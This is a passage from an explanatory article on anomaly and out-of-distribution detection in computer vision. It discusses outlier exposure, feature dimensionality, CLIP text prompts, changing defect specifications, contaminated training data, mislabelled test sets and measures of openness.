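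The drawback is that "not hotdog" comes to mean "like the other pictures in the training set". For example, a separate app also named *Not Hotdog*, a hobby project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, classified 94.8% of 3,415 test images correctly, but a program that always answered "not hotdog" would have scored 92.6%, because only about 7% of the images showed hotdogs. The network recognised 61% of the hotdogs. If hotdogs are normal, the 39% it missed are false alarms.

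The developer also tested the network on look-alikes that the training data had left out:

| Image | Correct answer | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Chili dog | hotdog | 3 of 12 |
| Empty hotdog bun | not hotdog | 31 of 40 |
| Corn dog | not hotdog | 8 of 10 |
| Bratwurst | not hotdog | 34 of 40 |
| Dachshund | not hotdog | 40 of 40 |

The network correctly rejected dachshunds, which have little in common with hotdogs. It accepted nearly a quarter of the empty buns and rejected three quarters of the chili dogs. The samples are small, especially for chili dogs, but the errors include both false positives and false negatives.

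Factories have used the same approach. *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes older inspection systems that learn from labelled defects and recognise only the categories they have learned. Labels were scarce and defects appeared that nobody had labelled, so the field moved towards detectors that learn from normal items. A developer who has a few defective items can still use them, and *AnomalousPatchCore* (2024) explores how to do so within a PatchCore detector.

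### Random photographs as stand-ins for anomalies

If real anomalies are scarce, a developer can train on unrelated images instead. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich named this technique "outlier exposure" in 2019. They reasoned that the internet has an almost unlimited supply of photographs that are probably not normal for any given task.

*Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, first released in 2020, tested how many random photographs a detector needs in training. Each of 30 ImageNet classes served as normal in turn, with the other 29 as anomalies. An ordinary two-class classifier learned to separate the normal class from random photographs that excluded the test classes. With the full set of random photographs, its mean AUROC was 97.7%, against 85.7% for the best specialised method of the time, which also used random photographs. The classifier needed only 64 of them to beat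 that method.

This was surprising because 64 photographs cannot cover everything that is not a dragonfly. One possible explanation was that the detector can learn many things from each photograph, since it contains fine textures as well as larger shapes. This was tested by blurring the photographs to remove the fine detail, and performance dropped quickly even with slight blurring.

*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) extended this work by comparing the classifier with a newer, stronger specialised method, which reached 91.6% without any random photographs. The classifier needed about 256 random photographs to match it. The paper also tested CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images and their accompanying texts. Given only the name of the normal class, CLIP reached 99.88% on the same 30 classes. Further training with random photographs raised this only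 to 99.90%, so the photographs were almost redundant for a large pretrained network on this benchmark.

The choice of photographs matters when there are very few. Liznerski and colleagues searched for the best and worst single photograph for each of ten ImageNet classes. A method that learns a compact region around the normal images averaged 79.3% with the best photographs and 39.2% with the worst, which is below chance. A developer could not have made this choice in advance, because the search used the test results to tell good photographs from bad.

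Random photographs help much less in factory inspection. On MVTec AD, the better of two methods that used them scored around 70%, compared with around 99% for PatchCore, and adding more photographs barely changed the result. Outlier exposure assumes that real anomalies differ from normal items in roughly the same ways as the stand-ins. A picture of a truck can teach a network to tell a dragonfly from a truck, but it contains little information about cracked screws. Several methods that do well on MVTec AD train on synthetic defects instead. These are closer to the anomalies that matter, but they limit the detector's training to the kinds of defects its developer thought to imitate.

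### Why richer features can make detection worse

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) argue in *No Free Lunch* that better networks will not remove the need for this guidance. A network that captures every property of an image also captures the one that makes it anomalous, but the other properties reduce that one's influence. They give the example of an explorer ranking the stones in a mine from most to least unusual. One stone is the largest, another the hardest and a third the softest. The more properties the explorer considers, the less any single one affects the ranking.

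Their mathematical model describes each item by d attributes. For normal items, the attributes are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An anomaly differs only in the first attribute, whose mean is shifted by Δ. The detector flags items that lie far from the centre, counting all attributes equally, so each irrelevant attribute adds random noise to the distance. For large d, with the threshold set y standard deviations above the average squared distance, recall exceeds the false positive rate by about

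Δ² · e^(−y²/2) / √(4πd),

which shrinks towards zero as d grows. At zero, the detector flags anomalies no more often than normal items, as a random one would.

Suppose the anomaly is shifted by three standard deviations and the developer accepts a false positive rate of 5%. An exact calculation for this model gives the following recall:

| Number of attributes | Recall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 10 | 49% |
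| 100 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 7.5% |

The anomaly is equally strange in every row, and only the number of irrelevant attributes changes.

Recall falls this quickly because the detector adds up the differences over all attributes. A detector that looked at each attribute separately and flagged the most extreme one would still have a recall of about 35% with 100 attributes and 19% with 1,000. But this would work only if each attribute had its own number. The features of a neural network usually mix several properties, so a developer cannot inspect the attributes one at a time.

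Reiss and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They used medical records, treating healthy patients as normal and patients with diabetes as anomalies, and added eight attributes one by one, starting with the most relevant. A nearest-neighbour detector improved up to the fourth attribute and got worse with each one after that. In tests on photographs of faces, existing methods detected an unfamiliar person or head angle well but an unfamiliar expression poorly.

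The features may still have contained information about expression. A simple classifier trained on the same features, but with labelled anomalies, generally did much better than the nearest-neighbour detector. It could learn from the labels which features to use, while the detector had no labels and had to treat a turned head and a frown as differences of the same kind.

A companion paper, *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023), concludes that a successful detector must use the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one. This is hard to do because nobody knows beforehand which attribute will be anomalous.

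### Naming the differences that do not matter

Developers may not know what the next anomaly will look like, but they often know of some differences that are harmless. In *Red PANDA*, Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022) built a method that uses this knowledge. They call a harmless difference a nuisance attribute, and give the example of a system that looks for traffic violations. If all the taxi drivers in its training videos are women and all the bus drivers are men, an ordinary detector is likely to flag a woman who is driving a bus lawfully.

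To use Red PANDA, the developer labels each normal training image with its value of the nuisance attribute, such as "photo" or "sketch". Training then pushes apart the features of images with the same label, but never those of images with different labels. Photos and sketches spread out over the same range, so the features should no longer indicate which group an image belongs to. A second network is trained to rebuild each image from its features and label, which discourages the first network from discarding other information. The detector scores a new image by the distance between its features and those of the nearest normal example.

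One test used photos and sketches of shoes, with slippers as the anomalies. The training data left out photos of sandals and sketches of boots, although sandals and boots were both normal and the detector was supposed to ignore whether an image was a photo or a sketch. The table compares Red PANDA with DN2, a nearest-neighbour detector that uses ImageNet features and is given no attributes to ignore.

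| What the AUROC compares | Ideal | Red PANDA | DN2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippers against all normal shoes | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Slippers against the left-out combinations | 100% | 72% | 46% |
| Left-out combinations against familiar shoes | 50% | 71% | 63% |

Red PANDA could detect slippers, which DN2 could not do at all. But in 71% of pairs, Red PANDA still gave an acceptable photo of a sandal or sketch of a boot a higher anomaly score than a familiar shoe. That was worse than DN2, and it means Red PANDA had not really learned to ignore the medium. It did better on SmallNORB, a collection of pictures of toys, where the nuisance attribute was the direction of the camera. The corresponding figure fell from 82% with DN2 to 58% with Red PANDA, while AUROC for the true anomalies rose from 91% to 95%.

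Labeling need not take much work, since Cohen and colleagues found that CLIP could tell the photos from the sketches with 99.97% accuracy. A more serious limitation is that the method needs a similar mix of items in each group, and they expect it to perform worse when the groups hardly overlap. They also acknowledge that separating attributes this way works less well on ordinary photographs than on synthetic or carefully prepared ones.

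Red PANDA assumes that the nuisance attribute never affects whether an item is acceptable. On the bottling line, a developer might label colour as a nuisance so that amber bottles pass. If overheating later turned some green bottles brown, the detector would have learned to ignore the only visible sign of overheating. Other methods rely on similar assumptions that are less explicit. For instance, a network trained to produce the same features for an image at any rotation may miss a part fitted at the wrong angle.

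### Describing normal in words

CLIP places images and texts in the same space of features, so that a photograph ends up close to a text that describes it. A developer can therefore define normal by writing a sentence. Liznerski and colleagues used two, "a photo of a" followed by the name of the normal class, and "a photo of something". If c₁ and c₂ are an image's cosine similarities to the first and second sentence (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), its anomaly score is

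e^(100·c₂) / (e^(100·c₁) + e^(100·c₂)).

A photograph with a similarity of 0.27 to "a photo of a hotdog" and 0.24 to "a photo of something" scores 0.05. A photograph of a cat with similarities of 0.22 and 0.24 scores 0.88. The factor of 100 turns small differences in similarity into large differences in score.

For industrial inspection, developers describe the condition of the item instead of its class. *Res²CLIP* (2026) describes normal with sentences such as "a photo of a flawless object", and also replaces "flawless" with "perfect", "clean" and "undamaged". Its only word for the anomalous condition is "damaged". *AF-CLIP* (2025) fixes the endings "without defect" and "with defect" and learns the rest of the text from other datasets that contain defects.

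A definition in words needs no training images, but it depends on how people used those words in the captions the network learned from. In experiments by Liznerski and colleagues, CLIP's AUROC was 98.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 59.0%, not far above chance, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Further training with normal digits and examples of handwritten letters raised the MNIST score to 96.0%. A network that has seen suitable examples can easily tell digits apart, so CLIP probably failed at first because it matched the digits poorly to the words.

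*NOVA* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in video, points out that networks of this type can place texts and images in different regions of the shared space. Even a well-worded description of normal behaviour may therefore lie far from videos of that behaviour. *Robust Zero-shot Anomaly Detection under Limited Auxiliary Anomaly Priors* (2026) also describes hand-written sentences as highly sensitive to wording.

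### How much of the definition comes from the words?

Many recent detectors keep the two sentences fixed and train an adapter, a small network that adjusts the image features, on real or synthetic anomalies. Researchers have commonly attributed these detectors' success to the meaning of the sentences. Basaran, Ceylan and colleagues tested this in *Do Words Matter?* (2026) by replacing the sentences with random numbers.

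Such a detector turns the normal and abnormal sentences into two unit vectors, a_N and a_A. Its score depends only on their difference, a_A − a_N, which points from normal to abnormal. If somebody replaces the sentences and the difference changes direction, a newly trained adapter can rotate the image features to match. Basaran and colleagues prove that the detector can then produce exactly the same results, provided that the difference keeps its length. The adapter cannot make up for a change in length, because the detector fixes the length of the image features. The difference has length √(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two sentences. Two sentences with a similarity of 0.98 give a length of 0.2, while two unrelated directions, with a similarity of 0, give 1.41. Replacing such sentences with unrelated directions, without correcting the length, therefore makes the detector's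 output about seven times as sensitive.

The proof shows only what a detector could learn, so Basaran and colleagues also trained detectors on seven medical datasets. When they replaced correct medical descriptions with random directions of matching length, AUROC changed by only 0.16% to 0.26% on average. When they let the length change, a clear difference in AUROC appeared, and restoring the length removed it without any text. In these detectors, the definition of normal comes from the training images and their labels, so rewriting the descriptions probably won't change it.

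The text can still make detection worse. Basaran and colleagues trained a single adapter for many products at once, with separate normal and abnormal sentences for each. The sentences for different products look distinct to a reader, but the difference between CLIP's normal and abnormal embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction for every product. Rotating these directions apart, which added no meaning, raised AUROC by 5.6% for whole images and 4.4% for individual pixels on VisA, an industrial dataset with 12 categories.

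None of this applies to detectors that use CLIP without further training, because they have no adapter to compensate for a change of direction. The sentences set the score directly, so "undamaged" has to serve as the specification. If a factory tolerates scratches shorter than a millimetre, the network would need to place a bottle with a half-millimetre scratch nearer to "undamaged" than to "damaged", but neither word includes that limit.

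## What happens when the definition is ambiguous or changes?

A short scratch on a bottle can be acceptable to one customer and a defect to another. The photograph and the detector's anomaly score are the same in both cases, but the correct label differs. The table shows four bottles, with invented scores, under three customers' rules.

| Bottle | Anomaly score | Customer A | Customer B | Customer C |
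|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 0.1 | normal | normal | normal |
| Faint stain | 0.4 | anomaly | normal | anomaly |
| Short scratch | 0.6 | anomaly | anomaly | normal |
| Crack | 0.9 | anomaly | anomaly | anomaly |

Customers A and B differ only in how strict they are, so the developer can serve both by setting the threshold to 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. AUROC is 100% for both. Customer C tolerates scratches but not stains, perhaps because a stain could mean that the bottle is dirty. No threshold separates the bottles C accepts from those C rejects, and AUROC falls to 75%, so the developer has to change how the detector scores bottles.

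### How often inspectors disagree

A single specification does not guarantee consistent labels, because people may apply it differently. In *Assessment of Aircraft Engine Blade Inspection Performance Using Attribute Agreement Analysis* (2022), 50 people each inspected 26 engine blades twice and judged whether each was fit for service. Eighteen were fit and eight were defective. All 50 people agreed on only four of the blades, but unanimity is harder to reach in a larger group. Two inspectors agreed on 65% of the blades, and five agreed on 31%. The average inspector gave the same verdict both times on 82.5% of the blades, and the correct verdict both times on 67.7%.

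Some of these people seem to have applied different standards. One gave the same verdicts in both rounds, rejecting all eight defective blades and 12 of the 18 good ones. Another changed at most one verdict between rounds and accepted seven of the eight defective blades both times. A detector trained on the blades the second person accepted would learn to classify most of the defects as normal. The results don't show whether that person overlooked the damage or saw it and judged it harmless.

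Raw agreement can also make inspectors look more reliable than they are. Two inspectors who each reject 5% of parts at random will agree on 90.5% of all parts. Quality Magazine therefore recommends Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when inspectors agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. In the blade study, none of the 50 people had a kappa above 0.8 against the correct answers, and 17 had 0.4 or less.

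### Retraining a detector after the specification changes

A factory may also change its specification on purpose. *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics to Address the Ambiguity* (Saito, Kamiya and Hotta, 2026) tests how well detectors adapt to such a change. The paper points out that some normal images in MVTec AD show dust or tiny scratches, and that a factory with better equipment might want to reject such products.

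Saito and colleagues' anomaly-to-normal experiment simulates a factory that relaxes its rules. They take one type of small defect, such as broken wires in a metal grid, and relabel its images as normal. Half of these images go into the training set, and the other half stay in the test set. The detector should accept the test images with this defect and still flag every other kind of defect. They repeat this for each defect type that covers less than 1% of the image on average.

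The normal-to-anomaly experiment simulates a factory tightening its rules for what counts as normal. MVTec AD has no suitable set of blemished items labelled as normal, so Saito and colleagues generated 40 blemished images. Twenty of them belong to the normal training set under the old rules and are removed from it under the new ones. The remaining 20 are used in the test, where they count as anomalies under the new rules.

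In each experiment, Saito and colleagues train one detector for each definition and show both detectors the same images of the redefined kind. They then calculate a measure called AUROC for specification changes, or S-AUROC. They give no formula, but their description is consistent with S-AUROC being the probability that a randomly chosen score from the detector that should reject these images is higher than a randomly chosen score from the detector that should accept them. Suppose three scratched bottles score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 before a factory accepts scratches, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.65 afterwards. The earlier score is higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so S-AUROC is 89%. A value of 50% would mean that retraining had made no overall difference to the scores of these images.

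The table shows five of the twelve methods that Saito and colleagues compared. FastFlow is the density method from the pathology test, and Dinomaly reconstructs the features of a pretrained network. GLASS learns to distinguish the features of normal images from features it has added noise to, and RePaste is their own extension of GLASS. The last two columns give the ordinary AUROC for whole images before and after the factory accepts the small defects.

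| Method | S-AUROC, anomaly-to-normal | S-AUROC, normal-to-anomaly | Ordinary AUROC, defects rejected | Ordinary AUROC, defects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 50.75% | 50.23% | 98.33% | 91.31% |
| FastFlow | 82.11% | 79.68% | 96.02% | 91.05% |
| Dinomaly | 84.70% | 81.88% | 98.49% | 93.74% |
| GLASS | 86.29% | 83.25% | 99.54% | 94.65% |
| RePaste | 86.88% | 83.75% | 99.45% | 94.77% |

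PatchCore hardly responded to either change, yet its ordinary AUROC was still fairly high after the defects became acceptable. This can happen because the redefined images are a minority of the normal test images. Suppose a test has 40 ordinary good items and 10 newly acceptable ones. A detector gives every ordinary item a lower anomaly score than the real defects, but it separates the newly acceptable items from those defects no better than chance. Its AUROC is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, although it has learned nothing about the new rule. A factory using this detector would still reject most of the newly acceptable items.

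S-AUROC can mislead in the other direction. If every redefined image scored 0.9 before the change and 0.8 after it, S-AUROC would be 100%, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still reject them all. Retraining a network can also shift its scores for every image. FastFlow beats PatchCore by 31 points on S-AUROC, but its ordinary AUROC after the change is slightly lower than PatchCore's. So either FastFlow still scores many of the accepted defects too high, or it has become worse at ranking other images. A developer would need both measures, and preferably the false positive rate on the redefined items.

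### How strong is the case for RePaste?

During training, RePaste cuts out any region with an anomaly score above 0.9 and blends it into the next training image. Rare details in normal images then appear more often, and the detector should learn to accept them. This raised S-AUROC over GLASS by only 0.59 points in the anomaly-to-normal experiment and 0.50 points in the normal-to-anomaly one. The published tables give no range over repeated runs, so the gains could be due to chance. When Saito and colleagues pasted the regions without blending them, S-AUROC fell by 5.49 points in the normal-to-anomaly experiment, although it rose by 0.60 points in the anomaly-to-normal one.

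The paper also gives two values for RePaste's ordinary image AUROC with the generated blemishes in the normal training set, 95.68% in the main comparison and 98.67% in the test of blending. RePaste's published average of 97.02% matches only the lower value, so the higher one is probably a mistake. GLASS also scored 95.68%, so at the lower value RePaste has no advantage on this measure.

On carpet images with generated blemishes, both GLASS and RePaste tended to flag the entire image instead of the blemish. Saito and colleagues think the detectors were responding to signs that the image was generated, probably its texture. The anomaly-to-normal experiment deserves more weight because it uses photographs of real damage, but both experiments rely on MVTec AD alone.

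### Why did PatchCore barely respond?

Saito and colleagues think that PatchCore often removes rare features when it reduces its collection of stored patches, so it doesn't learn the newly accepted defects well and still gives similar ones high scores.

This explanation is doubtful, because PatchCore's selection rule favours rare patches. Roth and colleagues chose this rule to preserve coverage of the feature space that random selection would lose. *SoftPatch* (2024), a paper on training with contaminated data, compared the two selection methods. Defective images made up 10% of the training data and appeared again in the test. PatchCore scored 68.3% with its usual rule and 89.6% with random selection, which suggests that the usual rule kept more of the defects. The random version also stored 1% of the patches instead of 10%, which may explain part of the difference.

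Another explanation in *SoftPatch* is that the defects in MVTec AD look so different from one another that a stored defect seldom matches a new one. Training on one broken grid would then do little to make PatchCore classify another as normal. This would explain an S-AUROC near 50% even if PatchCore had stored every accepted defect. Saito and colleagues could test the two explanations by letting PatchCore keep all its patches. If the S-AUROC stayed near 50%, the selection step could not be the cause.

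A detector that learns to accept a blemish may also become less sensitive to defects. *Sequential PatchCore* (2025) reports training a version of PatchCore on images with synthetic water stains. The detector then reacted less to stains but became worse at finding defects.

### Defects left in the normal training data

Defective items can also enter the normal training set when an inspector misses them. The training data may then look just like the data in the anomaly-to-normal experiment, but the detector is still supposed to flag these defects. If MVTec AD's defects seldom match one another, this contamination will probably do little harm unless nearly identical defects appear later.

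In *SoftPatch+*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested both situations by moving defective images into the training set until they made up 10% of it. When they removed those images from the test set, PatchCore's AUROC was 98.4%, compared with 98.9% with clean training data. When they left the images in the test set and trained on slightly rotated, shifted or noisy copies, AUROC fell to 77.8%. For hazelnuts, AUROC was 99.8% with the images removed from the test set and 40.6% with them left in.

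At 40.6%, PatchCore tended to score the defective hazelnuts as more normal than the good ones. It finds an almost exact match for a defective hazelnut whose copy is in storage, while a new good hazelnut always differs a little from the stored ones. Contaminating MVTec AD at 10% uses between 360 and 400 of its roughly 1,260 defective test images, or about 30%. If PatchCore ranked these as more normal than every good image and ranked everything else perfectly, its AUROC would be roughly 70%, close to the 68.3% that *SoftPatch* reports for unaltered copies.

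Wang and colleagues consider recurring defects more realistic, because defects on a production line often resemble one another. But a slightly altered copy of the same photograph is an extreme case of this, so the effect in a real factory probably lies somewhere between their two results.

Several methods try to remove the contamination before training. *BAAF* (McIntosh and Albu, 2026) divides the training images at random into several groups, usually four, and trains a separate detector on each. Each detector then scores the images outside its own group. The method discards any image that most of these detectors classify as anomalous and trains a final detector on the rest. At 10% contamination, with the same defects in the test set, the mean AUROC of eight detection methods fell from 96.2% to 76.2%. Filtering raised it to 93.3%. Wang and colleagues' SoftPatch+ discards suspicious patches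 instead of whole images.

| Defective share of training images | PatchCore without filtering | SoftPatch+ | PatchCore with BAAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77.8% | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 97.7% | 97.2% |
| 30% | 36.8% | 97.4% | 94.9% |
| 40% | 24.2% | 94.7% | 93.8% |

The first two columns of results come from Wang and colleagues, and the last comes from McIntosh and Albu. The two test set-ups differ slightly, so small differences between the filters mean little. Both filters clearly help when contamination is heavy.

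It is less clear how often contamination is this heavy. Wang and colleagues say that the share of defective products can reach 38.5%, but they cite a survey of mislabelled data in deep learning, which is weak evidence about factory output. The average person in the blade study accepted 16% of the defective blades in both rounds. If inspectors missed that share in a factory where 5% of parts were defective, only about 1% of the parts that passed inspection would be defective. The higher rates apply more to a factory that trains a detector on uninspected output.

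In at least one case, nobody added the contamination deliberately. *SoftPatch* reports many small scratches on supposedly normal items in the training images for one category of BTAD, another industrial dataset. PatchCore scored 87.1% on this category, and the SoftPatch method, which filters patches, scored 93.4%. The category also contains more defects that resemble one another, and contamination should do the most harm when defects are similar.

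### When filtering removes the wrong items

These filters treat rarity as a sign of a defect. On the bottling line with 10 amber bottles and 300 scratched ones, a filter might well discard the images of amber bottles. It might also keep the images of scratched bottles, since every group of training images would contain dozens of them and every detector would learn to accept them.

McIntosh and Albu acknowledge that a fault that keeps producing the same defect would break their assumptions. They tested this by contaminating each MVTec AD category mainly with its most common type of defect, which made up 12% of the training images on average. PatchCore with their filter still scored 97.8%. But people made these defects by hand, one at a time, so they probably vary more than scratches from a single misaligned guide rail.

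A filter could also undo a deliberate change of specification. If a factory decides to accept slightly broken grids and adds 20 images of them to the training set, the new images look just like contamination. A detector that ignores a few defective training images will do well if those images are mistakes, but badly if they reflect a new rule. The images don't show which case applies, so the developer has to tell the filter which unusual items to keep.

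### Normal items labelled as unknown in the test set

Mislabelled test items can lower the AUROC of a detector that follows the definition correctly. Suppose a test contains ten images labelled "unknown", but six of them show something the detector is supposed to recognise. A perfect detector scores the four real unknowns above every known image. The other six score like any other known image, so each ranks above a randomly chosen known image only half the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%. If a share p of the unknowns carry the wrong label, a perfect detector has an AUROC of about 1 − p/2.

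Such errors were common in tests of systems trained on ImageNet's standard set of 1,000 classes. These tests count an image as unknown only if it contains none of those classes, even in the background. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each commonly used test set and set aside the unclear cases. The last column of the table was calculated from their results using the formula above.

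| Test set of "unknown" images | Images that show a known class | Approximate AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70% |
| Species | 57.0% | 72% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 90% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 98% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 99% |

Some of the errors came from overlapping categories. For example, Places includes hayfields, and hay is an ImageNet class. Others came from individual photographs, such as a picture of the sky with a plane in it.

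These errors penalised better detectors more heavily. One test image showed a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, but the background contained oranges, and orange is an ImageNet class. A strong network recognised the oranges with high confidence, which the test counted as an error. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the test counted as correctly rejecting the image. In Species, more than 85% of the "unknown" images that one strong detector accepted contained a known object.

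Removing the mislabelled images from Species also widened the gap between two methods. Bitterwolf and colleagues set each method's threshold to accept 95% of known images, then measured the share of unknown images it also accepted. The removal lowered this share by 25.6 percentage points for a method based on the classifier's confidence and by 33.2 points for one based on distance to the training data.

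Images wrongly labelled normal lower the highest achievable score in the same way, especially in small test sets. If one of the 12 good toothbrushes in MVTec AD's test set had a flaw that a customer would reject, a detector that perfectly followed the customer's rule would score only about 96%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement test set called NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They still had to interpret ImageNet's definitions. One class carries both the general name "orangutan" and the scientific name of the Bornean species, so they decided that a Sumatran orangutan could not count as unknown. They left out any image that they could not confidently classify as showing a known or unknown object. Excluding these images makes the scores fairer, but a detector in use will still receive ambiguous images.

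## How open is the open world in which a detector is tested?

People who build a test set choose which unknown inputs to include and how to label them. Yang and colleagues point out that these choices usually restrict the open world in part. For example, their not-hotdog detector receives only realistic images, and industrial defect detection covers one product on one set of assembly lines. They add that the unknown space of "not-hotdog" or "defects" can still be large enough to break the closed-world assumption.

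Both claims can be true because a restriction can rule out many inputs and still leave too many to list. If sketches are ruled out, the not-hotdog detector may still be given selfies and photos of steaks, cats or anything else. A camera in a closed housing above a conveyor belt produces a much narrower range of images, but cracks can differ in position, length and direction, so no training set could contain every possible crack.

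### How test sets restrict the unknown

The simplest tests reuse a classification dataset. With MNIST, a researcher trains a detector on images of one handwritten digit, tests it on all ten digits, and repeats this with each digit as the normal class. Another common test treats six digits as known and four as unknown, and averages the results over five splits. In both tests, the only anomalies are other digits from the same dataset, so the detector is never tested on letters, smudges or blank pages.

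In out-of-distribution detection, the unknowns usually come from other datasets. *OpenOOD* divides them into near ones, which differ from the training data only in category, and far ones, which also differ obviously in style. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two other collections of small photographs, and the far sets include handwritten digits, clothing and textures. "Near" is a loose term. Pictures of clothing count as near for a network trained on digits because the backgrounds look similar.

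MVTec AD restricts its anomalies to its 73 types of damage, so a detector's score covers nothing else.

These choices affect how hard a test is. *OpenOOD* reports a complaint that early tests used easy unknowns, which a detector could find from superficial differences between two datasets. Detectors have scored above 99% on some benchmarks, leaving little to improve. *Large Scale Open Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2023) objects that an earlier large-scale test separated unknown images by visual similarity but not by meaning, and that common measures, including those based on ROC curves, do not evaluate a system as people would use it in a real task.

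You can tell little about how open a test is from its name. None of these tests meets the stricter definition of "open world" in Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open World Recognition*, under which a system must also learn the new classes. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) finds that few papers define their problem formally and that most are inconsistent with the original definitions of "open set" and "open world".

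### The openness measure

Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, proposed a number to describe how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (target classes + test classes))

The target classes are those the system has to identify, and the test classes include both known and unknown ones. If the numbers of training, target and test classes are equal, openness is 0 and the problem is completely closed. The square root makes openness rise gradually as the number of unknown classes grows.

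When six of the ten digits are known, there are six training classes, six target classes and ten test classes, so openness is 1 − √(12/16), or about 0.13. If a not-hotdog detector trains on hotdogs alone and its test contains 101 kinds of food, including hotdogs, openness is 1 − √(2/102), or about 0.86.

*Class Anchor Clustering* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues) gives the openness of several standard tests. The table adds the hotdog example and the test with one normal digit. In every row, the target classes are the same as the training classes.

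| Test | Training classes | Test classes | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six digits known, four unknown | 6 | 10 | 0.13 |
| Four vehicle classes known, ten animal classes unknown | 4 | 14 | 0.33 |
| One digit normal, nine anomalous | 1 | 10 | 0.57 |
| 20 TinyImageNet classes known, 180 unknown | 20 | 200 | 0.57 |
| Four vehicle classes known, 50 animal classes unknown | 4 | 54 | 0.63 |
| Hotdogs normal, 100 other foods anomalous | 1 | 101 | 0.86 |

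The TinyImageNet test and the test with one normal digit are equally open, because a tenth of the test classes are known in each. Openness does not measure how similar the classes are, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that similarity also affects difficulty. They describe TinyImageNet as challenging, and some of its classes are closely related, such as different breeds of dog. The test with 50 animal classes is more open, but it only requires a system to tell animals from vehicles.

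Openness also doesn't measure variation within a class. If a researcher added sketches of all 101 foods to the hotdog test, or photographed every dish in bad light, openness would still be 0.86. The measure makes even less sense for industrial inspection, because a test on bottles has only one class, scratched or not, and therefore an openness of 0.

A researcher could instead count each type of defect as a class. An MVTec AD category has about five types on average, which gives an openness of 1 − √(2/7), or 0.47. Splitting each type into a mild and a severe version would raise the openness to 0.59, even with the same images.

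Openness also depends on which classes the tester includes. Scheirer and colleagues expect it to approach 100% for almost any unconstrained real-world problem, because the number of classes that can turn up grows so quickly. The hotdog test's openness of 0.86 reflects the 100 other foods in the test set and doesn't account for what the app's users will photograph.

### Accepting only what lies close to the training data

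Scheirer and colleagues also suggested a measure called open space risk, which doesn't count classes. They call the region far from all known examples "open space", and a detector's open space risk is the share of its accepted region that lies there. Suppose a detector measures one feature and accepts values from 0 to 10, but only the values from 0 to 6 are close to training examples. Its open space risk is 4/10, or 40%.

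A developer can reduce this risk by making the detector stricter. Bendale and Boult prove that, for a family of methods whose scores fall with distance from the training data, some threshold reduces the risk to zero. They warn that the system may then generalize poorly or not at all. In the extreme case, a not-hotdog detector that accepts only its own training photographs has no open space risk, but it flags every new photograph of a hotdog.

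Low open space risk does not guarantee good detection either. Jafarzadeh and colleagues show that many modern networks confine their features to a bounded region, so almost any method can be said to have bounded open space risk. They cite a suggestion that unknown inputs whose features overlap with those of known inputs are at least as serious a problem. The detector classes such an input as known, however strict the limit on distance.

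### Why a detector needs some restriction

Suppose normal inputs take each of the ten values from 0 to 9 equally often. The developer accepts a false positive rate of 10%, so the detector can flag one value. Each of ten possible sources of anomalies always produces the same one of these values, and no two sources produce the same value.

A detector that flags 7 catches every anomaly from the source that produces 7 and none from the other nine. Its average recall over the ten sources is 10%, the same as its false positive rate. A detector that flagged 10% of inputs at random would do equally well. Flagging a different value changes which source the detector catches but leaves the average at 10%. Flagging two values raises both rates to 20%.

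The developer in this example already knows exactly how normal inputs are distributed, so more training data would not help, but information about the anomalies would. If the only real sources were those that produce 7 and 8, a detector that flagged 7 would have an average recall of 50% with the same false positive rate.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for any detector that scores one input at a time, there is some source of anomalies on which recall equals the false positive rate at every threshold. This is true even if the detector has a perfect model of the normal data.

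The proof assumes that different inputs can share a score. An anomalous source can then produce some of these inputs more often than the normal source does, and others less often, without changing how often each score occurs. Its scores are distributed exactly like normal ones, so no threshold can separate them.

In the example with ten values, the detector that flags 7 gives one score to 7 and another to the other nine values. Suppose an anomalous source produces 7 10% of the time and 3 the other 90%. The detector flags 10% of these anomalies, which is no better than chance, although the source is plainly different from the normal one.

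Someone who examined 100 inputs from this source together would notice about 90 threes instead of the expected ten or so. The result applies only when the detector must judge each input alone, as when a factory must accept or reject each bottle.

The result also doesn't show that a developer would care about the sources the detector misses. Each three in the example is identical to a normal input. Zhang and colleagues consider such overlap implausible for the usual pairs of image datasets, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples.

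If normal and anomalous data do not overlap, a perfect density model would detect every anomaly. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that models fail to flag house numbers because their density estimates contain errors. Le Lan and Dinh, however, doubt that such datasets are fully separate.

Zhang and colleagues still conclude that researchers have to specify which anomalies they care about. Every score trades better detection of some anomalies for worse detection of others, so a comparison between detectors is useful only for a stated family of anomalies.

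### Which restrictions make detection learnable?

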